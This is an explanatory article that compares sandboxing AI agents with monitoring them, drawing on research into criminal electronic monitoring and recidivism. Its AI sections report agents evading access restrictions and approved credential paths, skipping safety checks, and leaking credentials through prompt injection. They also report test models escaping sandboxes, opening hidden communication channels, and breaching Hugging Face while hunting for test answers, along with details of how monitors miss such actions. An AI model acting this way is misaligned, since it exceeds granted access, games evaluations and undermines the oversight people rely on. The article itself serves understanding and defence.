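# Monitoring instead of confining deployed AI agents, and what research on criminal supervision warns

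## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent instead of confining it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. A developer can limit the damage an agent might do either by confining it so that it cannot take harmful actions, or by giving it wide access and monitoring what it does. Developers increasingly choose monitoring. Criminal courts made a similar change decades ago, when they began putting ankle monitors on people who might otherwise have gone to prison, and researchers have studied the results ever since.

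A company might use a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. Under confinement, the agent works on a copy of the code, with no internet connection and no customer records. It edits files, runs tests and proposes a change, and an engineer decides whether to put that change live. If the agent misreads the task and deletes a folder, the original is unharmed. Under monitoring, the agent can log in to the live billing system, find and repair the account that triggered the bug, and release the fix at any hour without waiting for an engineer. A second AI system reads its commands and flags unusual ones. This is faster and needs fewer people, but the same mistake would delete real records unless the second system caught it in time.

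### Sandboxes, approvals and monitors

The copy with no internet connection is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what an agent can reach or change. Sandboxes are the main form of confinement for AI. Codex, a coding agent from the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, is a useful example because its users can set each control separately. OpenAI says that by default Codex runs with network access off and can typically touch only the current workspace, roughly the project folder it is working on. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent choosing to comply. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, the same limits apply to any program Codex starts, such as a test runner.

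A permission is standing approval for a kind of action, such as reading certain files, writing to a folder or accessing a website. Codex groups permissions into modes. In the strictest mode, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the usual mode for local work, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace. A third mode, which OpenAI calls "danger-full-access", removes the file and network boundaries.

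Human approval applies to a single step. The agent stops, shows what it is about to do, and waits for a person to approve it. Codex has a separate setting for how often the agent asks, ranging from before any command outside a trusted set to never. If a user picks full access and "never", the agent runs with no technical boundary and no human approval.

Approval wears people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which concerns a rival coding agent, describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic calls its sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability, and calls switching off the prompts unsafe in most situations. Its users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. (Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, as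 the company concedes, so the figure alone can't show that people had stopped reading.)

The proposed solution is an AI monitor, a system that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. The monitor is usually another AI model, and it sometimes also reads the agent's written reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before it acts. Monitors differ in what they can do about a suspicious action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that decides, in place of a human, whether Codex may cross the sandbox boundary, so it can block an action before it happens. OpenAI (2026) also runs an AI system that reads Codex logs when a security alert reports something unusual, works out what the user asked for and what the agent did, and sends its analysis to the security team. This second system reviews actions only after they happen, so it can't prevent them.

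All of these measures belong to AI control, which uses restrictions, monitoring and human review to limit the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. Choosing between a sandbox and a monitor is therefore a choice within AI control about how much to rely on each.

### Electronic monitoring of people

Electronic monitoring (EM) uses a worn device to track a person's location, or whether they are at home, as a condition of release or as a sentence. Most EM relies on one of two technologies. A radio-frequency device on the ankle communicates with a receiver in the home, which detects only whether the wearer is in range. A GPS device uses satellite signals to locate the wearer, at home or elsewhere.

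The *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program* page from the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago and its suburbs, shows how electronic monitoring works day to day. A typical curfew keeps a person at home for 12 hours and leaves the other 12 for work, school and errands. Under a 24-hour curfew, the person may leave only at times the court sets for tasks like groceries and laundry. Some people accused of domestic violence instead have an exclusion zone, a fixed area around the protected person's addresses, and must also stay at least 2,500 feet from that person at all times.

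If the wearer is late home, the device triggers an alert. Staff investigate, the supervising officer may file a non-compliance report, and the court may impose sanctions. If the wearer enters an exclusion zone, staff contact the police immediately, and officers go to check on the protected person. Failing to charge the battery can also lead to a report, so some of what the system detects has little to do with crime.

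Courts and prisons use EM at three stages. Before trial, it is a condition of release. At sentencing, it can be the sentence or part of one. After prison, it can be a condition of supervision or the price of getting out early; Combs (2026), in *730 ILCS 5/5-8A-3*, summarises an Illinois law that lets some prisoners serve part of their term at home with a monitor. The balance between these uses varies. In England and Wales, where radio-frequency tags arrived in 1999 and GPS in 2018, most monitored people are on bail or under supervision after prison, as Gormley and Hamilton (2025), in *Electronic Monitoring*, point out. Only 3,427 people there wore a device as part of a court-imposed sentence in June 2025, about 3% of everyone serving a court order. (Some of those devices detect alcohol in sweat and don't track location at all.)

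The stage at which monitoring is used affects what it replaces. A prisoner who goes home early with a tag would otherwise still be in a cell. It is much less clear what the tag replaces for a defendant awaiting trial, because the judge might have chosen either jail or ordinary release with a court date.

In criminal supervision, a technical violation is a breach of a supervision rule that would not be a crime for anyone else. Geoffrey Seymore, an Illinois defendant facing drug charges, left his home while on pretrial release with electronic monitoring, and the court ordered 30 days in jail (Cutinello, *State argues jail time for pretrial release violations not eligible*). The state's Supreme Court later held that credit for good behaviour can't shorten this kind of sanction (Lawson, 2025, *Quick Takes on Illinois Supreme Court Opinion Issued Thursday, December 4, 2025*). Revocation goes further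 than a fixed sanction because the authorities withdraw the conditional freedom itself and return the person to custody. The equivalent for an AI agent is withdrawing its access.

Recidivism is new offending after a sentence or release, and researchers usually measure it by rearrest or reconviction. Gormley and Hamilton call comparisons of reoffending a common but imperfect yardstick. An arrest record contains only the offences police discover, and a tag that logs someone's movements could change how many they discover.

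Net-widening is the use of an alternative to custody on people who would otherwise have been free or under lighter supervision. In *Punitive Surveillance*, Weisburd (2022) draws on almost 250 public agency records about ankle monitoring in the United States and argues that no empirical evidence shows that monitoring consistently replaces incarceration. Weisburd also argues that courts often add it to probation or parole (supervision in the community, in place of prison or after it). If that is right, many people wearing ankle monitors would not otherwise be incarcerated, so the usual defence that monitoring is better than incarceration does not apply to them.

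### Three conditions and two comparisons

So there are three conditions to distinguish: free, monitored and confined. Whether monitoring works depends on whether it is compared with confinement or with freedom, and it can be better than one and worse than the other.

Suppose a county puts 100 people on ankle monitors, and police rearrest 20 of them within a year. The county has the same records for similar people who went to prison, counted from the day they got out, and for similar people who went home without a monitor.

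| Condition | Rearrests per 100 people in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Free | 15 |
| Monitored | 20 |
| Confined, then released | 30 |

The sheriff reports that monitoring cuts rearrests by a third, while a defence lawyer says that it raises them by a third. Their arithmetic is correct, but the sheriff compares 20 with 30 and the lawyer compares 20 with 15.

To know whether the programme helped, the county needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same 100 people under the other arrangement. That depends on how many of them were really headed for prison. Call that share *p*. Without the programme, the expected number of rearrests is 30*p* for every 100 people from those who would have gone to prison, plus 15(1 − *p*) from those who would have gone free, which comes to 15 + 15*p*. With monitors it is 20. The two are equal when *p* is one third. If 80 of the 100 were headed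 for prison, the county would have seen 27 rearrests without monitors, and the programme prevented seven. If only ten were, it would have seen 16.5, and the programme added three or four. (This assumes that the rates in the table hold for everyone in the group, which real data would rarely allow.)

Net-widening therefore raises concerns about fairness, and in this example it also determines whether the programme reduces crime at all. The calculation doesn't account for people in prison being unable to commit burglaries outside it, which matters to many voters.

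With AI agents, the comparison could easily go the other way. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs on live systems with no monitor and causes 12 damaging incidents. With a monitor it causes three, and in a sandbox it causes none but can't finish some of the jobs. The developer can truthfully say that monitoring prevents three quarters of the incidents. A critic can also truthfully say that it allowed three incidents that a sandbox would have prevented. Who has the better point depends on where the agent would have run without the monitor. If the company would have given it full access anyway, the monitor is a gain. If the company took the agent out of the sandbox because it had the monitor, the three incidents count against the monitor, and the company has to weigh them against the extra work the agent got done.

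### Where monitoring shades into confinement

Real arrangements don't fit neatly into three categories. An Illinois Supreme Court ruling on 19 November 2026 shows how close monitoring can come to confinement, at least in law. *Electronic monitoring counts toward prison sentence* (Hecke, 2026) describes the case. Prosecutors in Kendall County charged Randall Stafford with aggravated domestic battery in 2020. He was released on bond with a GPS monitor and generally had to stay home, though he could get permission to leave for court, medical care, job interviews and a weekly grocery trip with his mother. After his conviction, he was sentenced to six years in prison. The trial judge subtracted the 131 days he had spent in jail but refused to count the roughly 629 days he had spent on the monitor.

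The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that refusal. Under the SAFE-T Act, the state's criminal justice reform law, judges must give credit for home confinement that significantly limits a person's freedom. This includes electronic monitoring and curfews that restrict movement for at least 12 hours a day, so a person who may be out for up to half of every day can still qualify. The state had objected that a judge, not a supervising agency, had set Stafford's conditions. The court replied that judges normally order the conditions of release and agencies enforce them. Stafford's credit rises from 131 days to about 760, or just over two years of a six-year term.

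The typical Cook County curfew is also twelve hours long. It leaves people free to hold a job and attend school, yet it appears to be right at the threshold where Illinois begins to count a day at home as a day in prison.

The ruling is narrow. The court was interpreting a statute about sentence credit, and it did not find that being confined at home is the same as being in jail. Legislators could also change the law again. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4103* (2025), a bill introduced in October 2025, would delete both the credit and the 12-hour definition. Weisburd goes much further than the court and argues that intensive monitoring is itself a form of incarceration. Even the narrow ruling creates a difficulty for research, because a study that puts Stafford in the same "monitored" group as someone who only has to avoid one street is averaging over very different restrictions.

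AI developers combine monitoring with confinement, so the two categories overlap. Anthropic's automatic reviewer approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in isolated environments because the reviewer may let some risky actions through. OpenAI also uses automatic approval for its own staff's coding agents, but requires them to work in a sandbox and does not give them open-ended internet access.

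Sandboxes also vary in how much they confine. A user can let the agent write to more folders, reach more websites and run more commands outside the sandbox, and with enough exceptions the sandbox confines very little. "Monitoring instead of confining" is therefore best understood as a gradual shift toward giving the agent more access, with the developer relying more on reading what it does. For any particular system, the useful questions are what the agent still can't do and whether anyone can stop an action before it takes effect.

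### An analogy and three warnings

The analogy between an AI agent and a person on an ankle monitor may fail in places. The person can lose a job or go to prison, and it is far from obvious that an agent faces anything comparable. A developer can also copy, retrain or switch off an agent, which no court can do to a defendant. There is no established literature that makes the comparison at length. A finding about people applies to agents only if whatever produced it is also present in agents, and that has to be argued separately for each finding.

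Three warnings from criminal supervision seem worth testing in this way. One is that monitoring can increase the total amount of supervision without greatly reducing the number of people locked up, because a cheap option that looks mild is easy to use on people who would not have been locked up anyway. Similarly, monitoring might make managers comfortable putting AI agents into payroll or hospital systems where they would otherwise have allowed none.

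Monitoring can also escalate minor violations. A device that checks compliance all day will detect more violations than an officer who telephones once a week, and each one could send the person back to custody, even if the cause was only a late bus or a flat battery. Similarly, if an AI monitor flags thousands of minor oddities, its owners can either cut off useful agents over trivia or get used to ignoring alerts.

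The last warning is that people on monitors may behave differently than they would have in confinement, both while they wear the device and after it comes off. They may behave better if they keep a job and family they would have lost in prison, or worse if the tag leaves them an opportunity that confinement would have removed. The point about opportunity carries over most directly to AI agents. A monitored agent with a login to the customer database can delete it, so the outcome depends on what the agent does and how quickly somebody responds, whereas a sandbox with no route to the database would make the deletion impossible.

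## How are deployed AI agents monitored, and what are they allowed to do in return?

OpenAI's engineers use coding agents that run in a sandbox but have access to some of the company's internal systems. The agents can read the documentation and code for the safeguards that limit them, and in some cases could try to change those safeguards. OpenAI relies on an AI monitor to catch what goes wrong in those systems. The company described this monitor in March 2026, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports its design and the first counts.

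### From an action to a human reviewer

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug when the system denies it access to a file, so it finds another way to the file and finishes the job. The monitor (GPT-5.4 Thinking, at the time of the account) reviews the session only after it ends, within 30 minutes. It receives all of the engineer's requests, the agent's replies and written reasoning, and each tool call and its result. It looks for behaviour that doesn't fit what the engineer wanted or that breaks OpenAI's security rules. If it finds any, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate. People see only the sessions that the monitor flags.

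This monitoring is asynchronous. It runs alongside or after an action, so the action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and says it might eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

Over five months the system checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, or at most one in 20,000 if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. These alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan of its own.

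The monitor covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. Even 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. There is no particular reason to think agents in these set-ups behave better than those in standard ones.

In most of the cases the monitor caught, agents were too willing to work around a restriction to finish a user's task, especially if the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways of evading the restriction, some of which would have made its actions look less suspicious, before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. The company says it has seen no sign of motives beyond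 the task, such as self-preservation.

OpenAI can't yet measure with confidence how often its monitor misses problems in ordinary traffic, so the absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and some they had not reported, but employees can only report what they notice. It also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI concedes that the test was easier than real work in several respects. Using one of a company's models to check its others is a further concern, because if the models shared a flaw, the monitor might overlook the behaviour it should report, and the alert counts would look the same.

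The monitor reads the agent's reasoning because it reveals a lot about the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in 24 simulated environments, where a monitor had to infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour. Monitors earned a higher score both for catching problems and for not flagging sessions that had none. Those that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower overall than the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, though OpenAI attributes part of the drop to how the tests were graded. In tests of agents acting against their instructions or their users' interests, the score was close to 100%.

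Monitoring results also influence decisions about access. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card argues that the model probably lacks the long-range autonomy to sabotage research inside OpenAI, and part of the evidence is how similar models behaved while OpenAI monitored them at work. Monitoring therefore helps to justify granting access as well as to limit the harm from access already granted, and a monitor that missed too much would fail at both.

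### Agents that other companies build

OpenAI runs a related system on agents that outside developers build with its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly in consequential situations, such as when it transfers sensitive data or deletes things. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the system's use with Astra, OpenAI's most capable model family, in ChatGPT, Codex and the API (the interface developers' software uses to send requests to a model).

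The system's ability to intervene depends on how the developer's software connects to OpenAI. An agent's job usually takes many requests, and OpenAI can stop the job only if it can tell that a new request continues a conversation it has already flagged. Three features of its Responses API make this possible: one keeps the model's reasoning from request to request, one holds a continuous connection open, and one condenses a long history. If the developer uses none of them, OpenAI can still send the developer an alert but doesn't stop the agent automatically. The system doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, another way of connecting, though other safety checks do.

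| How the agent connects | Monitored | Can alert the developer | Can stop the agent automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses API, with at least one of the three features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

Two companies could therefore run nearly the same agent on the same model but have very different protection, because of a choice an engineer may have made for speed or convenience. Alerts also reach only developers who have set up a system to receive them.

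The monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent may already have deleted the files before an automatic stop ends the conversation, and the stop doesn't restore them. An alert can show that OpenAI registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped working, so the developer has to check. OpenAI tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

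If the monitoring system pauses a chat, the user can read its findings, compare them with what the agent did and, where the product offers the option, resume the chat. The monitor stays active and can pause the chat again. A conversation stopped through the API can't resume. As OpenAI acknowledges, the chat ends without a detailed explanation on mobile or where a customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data, so the customers with the strictest privacy terms learn least about what their agent may have done.

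### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with the company's models, including use of Claude Code, to examine how closely people supervise an agent when they can choose. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more, on around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the numbers as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Claude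 Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be users finding the setting.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. OpenAI's review can come up to half an hour after a session ends, so an agent working this long could do a great deal before anyone looked. Among the wider range of agents customers build on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 80% figure is probably too high.

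By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about commands. In August the company began making auto mode, its automated check, the default for individual and team subscribers.

Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without the check, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go first to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again more slowly, reasoning through the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second review cut this to 0.4%. But among 52 real cases where Claude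 had overreached, the second review raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission for a drastic step the user had never mentioned.

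Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's reasoning from its check, whereas OpenAI's monitor can read it. Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the results of its tools, the check did worse on the overreach cases. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two systems do different jobs. Deciding whether to block a deletion depends mostly on what the user authorised, while the agent's reasoning is far more useful for detecting hidden intentions. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary.

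A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a human.

To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Tiredness seems to have contributed, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the humans approved, the humans caught six that auto mode allowed, and both missed 110.

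This is good evidence that the check works better than people clicking through prompts. It is weaker evidence about how the check compares with a careful engineer working on a live database, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had none of their own work to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. As with ankle monitors, the benefit depends on what the check replaces. Auto mode adds supervision to the quarter of sessions that had no checks, but it may reduce supervision for someone who used to read every prompt closely.

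Meanwhile the agents' access has grown. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 that access was routine. Anthropic reasons that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access and greater capability have increased the damage a failure could do. Expected harm can therefore rise even as failures become less likely. If the chance of a failure falls to a tenth and the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the expected harm is ten times higher. The company still favours deployment, provided that something caps the damage, because the work agents can do has become so valuable.

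### The case for limits outside the agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The engineers who run it assume that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, whether by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. They sum up their position as "The environment is the policy." An agent may not follow its instructions, and it may get around any control within its reach.

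Four incidents led them to this view, none of which involved an attacker. One agent's login expired during a test, so it obtained a new one outside the system that was supposed to issue them. Another had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free service on the public internet. A third found a customer's secret credential in some code, repeated it in its report and stored it in its own memory with a warning to leave it alone. The fourth was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after three, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one where a shutdown had been safe.

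Microsoft responded with four layers of control:

- **Isolation.** The agent's code runs in its own small virtual machine, away from the software that governs it. Outgoing connections fail unless the platform allows them.
- **Credentials.** The agent never holds a real password or key. It gets a placeholder, which a system outside the virtual machine exchanges for a short-lived credential that works for one operation at one destination.
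- **Approval by risk.** A separate guard is meant to weigh what an action does, what it would affect and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions go ahead and the rest wait for a person.
- **The user's own authority.** The agent can't do more for someone than that person is allowed to do, so a junior employee can't borrow an administrator's powers through it.

The isolation and credential layers would block the new login and the image upload. Removing secrets from what the agent reads would have dealt with the third incident, but this was still an internal pilot. The shutdown is harder to prevent because the agent had the authority to shut machines down and used a permitted route. A technical boundary could have stopped it only by blocking legitimate shutdowns too. Microsoft is therefore building the guard, which does much the same job as Anthropic's check. Until it is ready, the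 agent can read freely, a human must approve every change, and deletions are blocked.

So the slogan overstates the disagreement. Microsoft also wants each action judged individually, but by something the agent can't reach, and with firm limits in place in case the judgement is wrong. Those limits can also fail. The team recently found that an agent could still carry out an action blocked in one tool by using another.

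### Why most systems use both

Some attacks show no signs that a monitor could detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, described in Anthropic's account of its products, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards on the model check for departures from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or stopped the outgoing message would have prevented the leak whatever the instruction was.

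Confinement can also reduce supervision. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it write inside its workspace but denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. The agent could take more actions without asking because the sandbox limited the harm it could do.

But a boundary has to let some things through, and in another case files left by a permitted route. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, needs to contact the company's servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic has since closed that route.

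Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and corporate security teams found that their own monitoring software couldn't detect what happened there. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### When OpenAI's confinement failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, using sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research model did most of it,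 and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to agents looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no known solution. The agents kept going and set up an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he said.

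That describes how the breach began better than how it developed. OpenAI's later investigation found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started gaining access and collecting information for the group. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that confined the agents, but they found weaknesses that nobody knew about. The monitors that check models' written reasoning in most of OpenAI's internal coding work were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted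 on it, and staff had seen some of the warning signs weeks before.

The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, so the incident doesn't show how often a deployed agent would do the same. When OpenAI reran this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Researchers quoted in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

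OpenAI has since strengthened both kinds of protection. It is building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further. It now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every workload in which they can use tools.

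## Do people on electronic monitors reoffend less than people sent to prison?

People on electronic monitors usually reoffend less than people sent to prison. Researchers in Argentina, Australia, France, Norway and Sweden all estimate that people who served their time on a monitor reoffended less than they would have after prison. Most of the estimated reductions are between about 5 and 22 percentage points, though some estimates are much less reliable than others.

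Simply comparing the two groups' reoffending rates would be less reliable, because judges tend to give monitors to lower-risk people. *Better at Home than in Prison?* (Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey, 2016) cites French figures from 2000 to 2006 in which 72% of people on monitors had a job before their conviction, compared with 34% of prisoners, and 42% had a partner, compared with 23%. People with a job and a partner are less likely to reoffend wherever they serve their sentence.

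Researchers can adjust for jobs, partners and criminal records, which are all on file. But a French judge also meets each candidate for 20 or 30 minutes before deciding who gets a monitor, and may form a view of their motivation that is never recorded. If the more motivated people get the monitors, researchers who adjust for everything on file will still attribute some of their good behaviour to the monitor. This is called the selection problem, and it undermined most of the early research on electronic monitoring.

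### Comparing judges instead of defendants

One solution is to find a court that assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a lottery gives 100 people to a strict judge and 100 to a lenient one. Because of the lottery, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The strict judge puts 10 people on monitors and the lenient judge puts 50. Everyone else goes to prison.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
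| --- | --- | --- |
| People on monitors | 10 | 50 |
| of whom reoffend | 1 | 17 |
| People in prison | 90 | 50 |
| of whom reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Total who reoffend | 51 | 47 |

Across both judges, 18 of the 60 monitored people (30%) and 80 of the 140 prisoners (57%) reoffend. Monitoring seems to cut reoffending by 27 percentage points.

Now ignore who got a monitor and compare the judges' whole caseloads. The lenient judge's group has four fewer reoffenders. The groups started out alike, and the only difference in their treatment is that the lenient judge monitored 40 more people, so the effect on those 40 must account for the four:

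(47 − 51) / (50 − 10) = −4 / 40 = −0.10

Monitoring reduced reoffending by 10 points among those 40 people. The rest of the 27-point gap came from the judges' choices about whom to monitor.

Economists call this an instrumental variable design, with the judge as the instrument. It fails if the assignment isn't random or if the judges differ in some other way that affects reoffending. For example, if the strict judge also gave longer sentences, the extra months could have caused the extra crimes. The lenient judge would also have to monitor everyone the strict judge would, or the 40 isn't a simple count of people whose treatment changed.

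The 10-point estimate applies only to the 40 people whose treatment depended on which judge they got. It may not hold for the ten whom both judges would have monitored or the 50 whom both would have sent to prison.

A staggered rollout allows the same kind of comparison, but between courts instead of judges. If monitors reach one city's courts in 2000 and another's in 2003, two similar people convicted in the two cities in 2001 have very different chances of getting one, for reasons unrelated to their character. The main danger is that the courts that started early already differed from the others, perhaps because reoffending was already falling there.

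In practice, judges and courts usually differ by much less than 40 percentage points in how often they use monitors. Researchers have to divide a small, noisy difference in reoffending by this small difference in monitor use, so they need large samples and still get wide margins of error.

### Argentina: a lottery for judges

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, studied the Province of Buenos Aires, where courts drew lots to decide which days each judge was on duty. People the police arrested went before the judge on duty that day. The judges disagreed sharply about monitoring. Some thought that holding unconvicted people for long periods in overcrowded prisons violated their rights, while others put victims first. Only 100 of the 293 judges ever used electronic monitoring.

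Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared 386 men released from electronic monitoring with 1,140 released from prison, matched on age, type of crime, criminal history, and the date and length of detention. The monitored men wore the device for an average of 420 days while awaiting trial or a final verdict. Over an average of almost three years after release, 13.2% of them returned to detention for a new crime, compared with 22.4% of the former prisoners.

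That is a raw gap of 9 points. The judge lottery gave an effect of 11 to 16 points, or roughly half the rate after prison. So, unlike in the made-up example, removing the judges' choices didn't shrink the gap, which suggests that the judges weren't very good at picking safe people, or weren't trying to. There is another sign of this. If judges who used monitors had given them to the safest defendants, the people they sent to prison should have been a riskier group than the prisoners of judges who never used monitors. In fact the reoffending rates were 22.1% and 22.8%. (The programme never had more than 300 bracelets at a time, so picking out a few safe people might not have shown up in these figures.)

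Of the monitored men, 58% were accused of aggravated robbery and 8% of homicide, so the finding isn't limited to people who were harmless to begin with.

However, the 16-point estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. About 60% of the monitored men had spent some time in prison before they got a bracelet, which blurs the comparison. The prisons also had overcrowding, riots and food shortages, so replacing a better prison with a monitor might reduce reoffending much less.

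Sixty-six of the 386 monitored men (17%) broke their bracelets and fled, whereas the prison sample had no recorded escapes. The police caught 18 of the 66 for new crimes, and the main estimates include them as reoffenders. In 2008 a man on a monitor escaped and killed a family of four, and the province then suspended the programme. He was being monitored over a gun charge and had an old conviction for a triple murder.

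Despite the murders, monitored men as a group still reoffended less than former prisoners. Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated a net benefit of $18,460 for each person monitored, even assuming that everyone who escaped would reoffend. Most of that is the $15,840 saved on prison. But the calculation puts the cost of the average crime at about $340, based on victims' material losses. At that value, even a large increase in crime would add little to the estimated cost, and a handful of murders would hardly affect the total.

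### New South Wales: two ways of counting time

Sydney's programme was stricter about whom it accepted, taking only people whose offences and records were non-violent and whose sentences were 18 months or less. A judge had to decide that the offence deserved custody, and for how long, before considering whether the person could serve the time at home, so in principle everyone on a monitor would otherwise have been in prison. Besides wearing an ankle device, they had home visits, drug and alcohol tests, counselling, and pressure to work or train.

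*Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, a working paper by Williams and Weatherburn (2019), studied sentences from 2000 to 2007. Sydney courts assign judges by availability and workload, which is close to random. Judges at the lenient end referred about 25% of eligible people for a monitoring assessment, and judges at the strict end about 2%. Williams and Weatherburn used these referral rates rather than the final decisions because corrections officers screened people after the referral, which could have reintroduced the selection problem.

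The main analysis covered 7,366 people. Monitored people were 25 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years after adjusting only for the court and the year, and about 15 points less likely after also adjusting for everything else on file. The judge method gave a similar estimate, a fall of 16 points from 58% to 42%.

The whole effect came from people under 30, whose reoffending fell from 64% to 21%. Older people showed no detectable difference. A 43-point drop is enormous for a criminal justice programme, and it comes from half of an already noisy sample, so its exact size is probably unreliable. Williams and Weatherburn also left out Aboriginal defendants, so the results may not apply to them.

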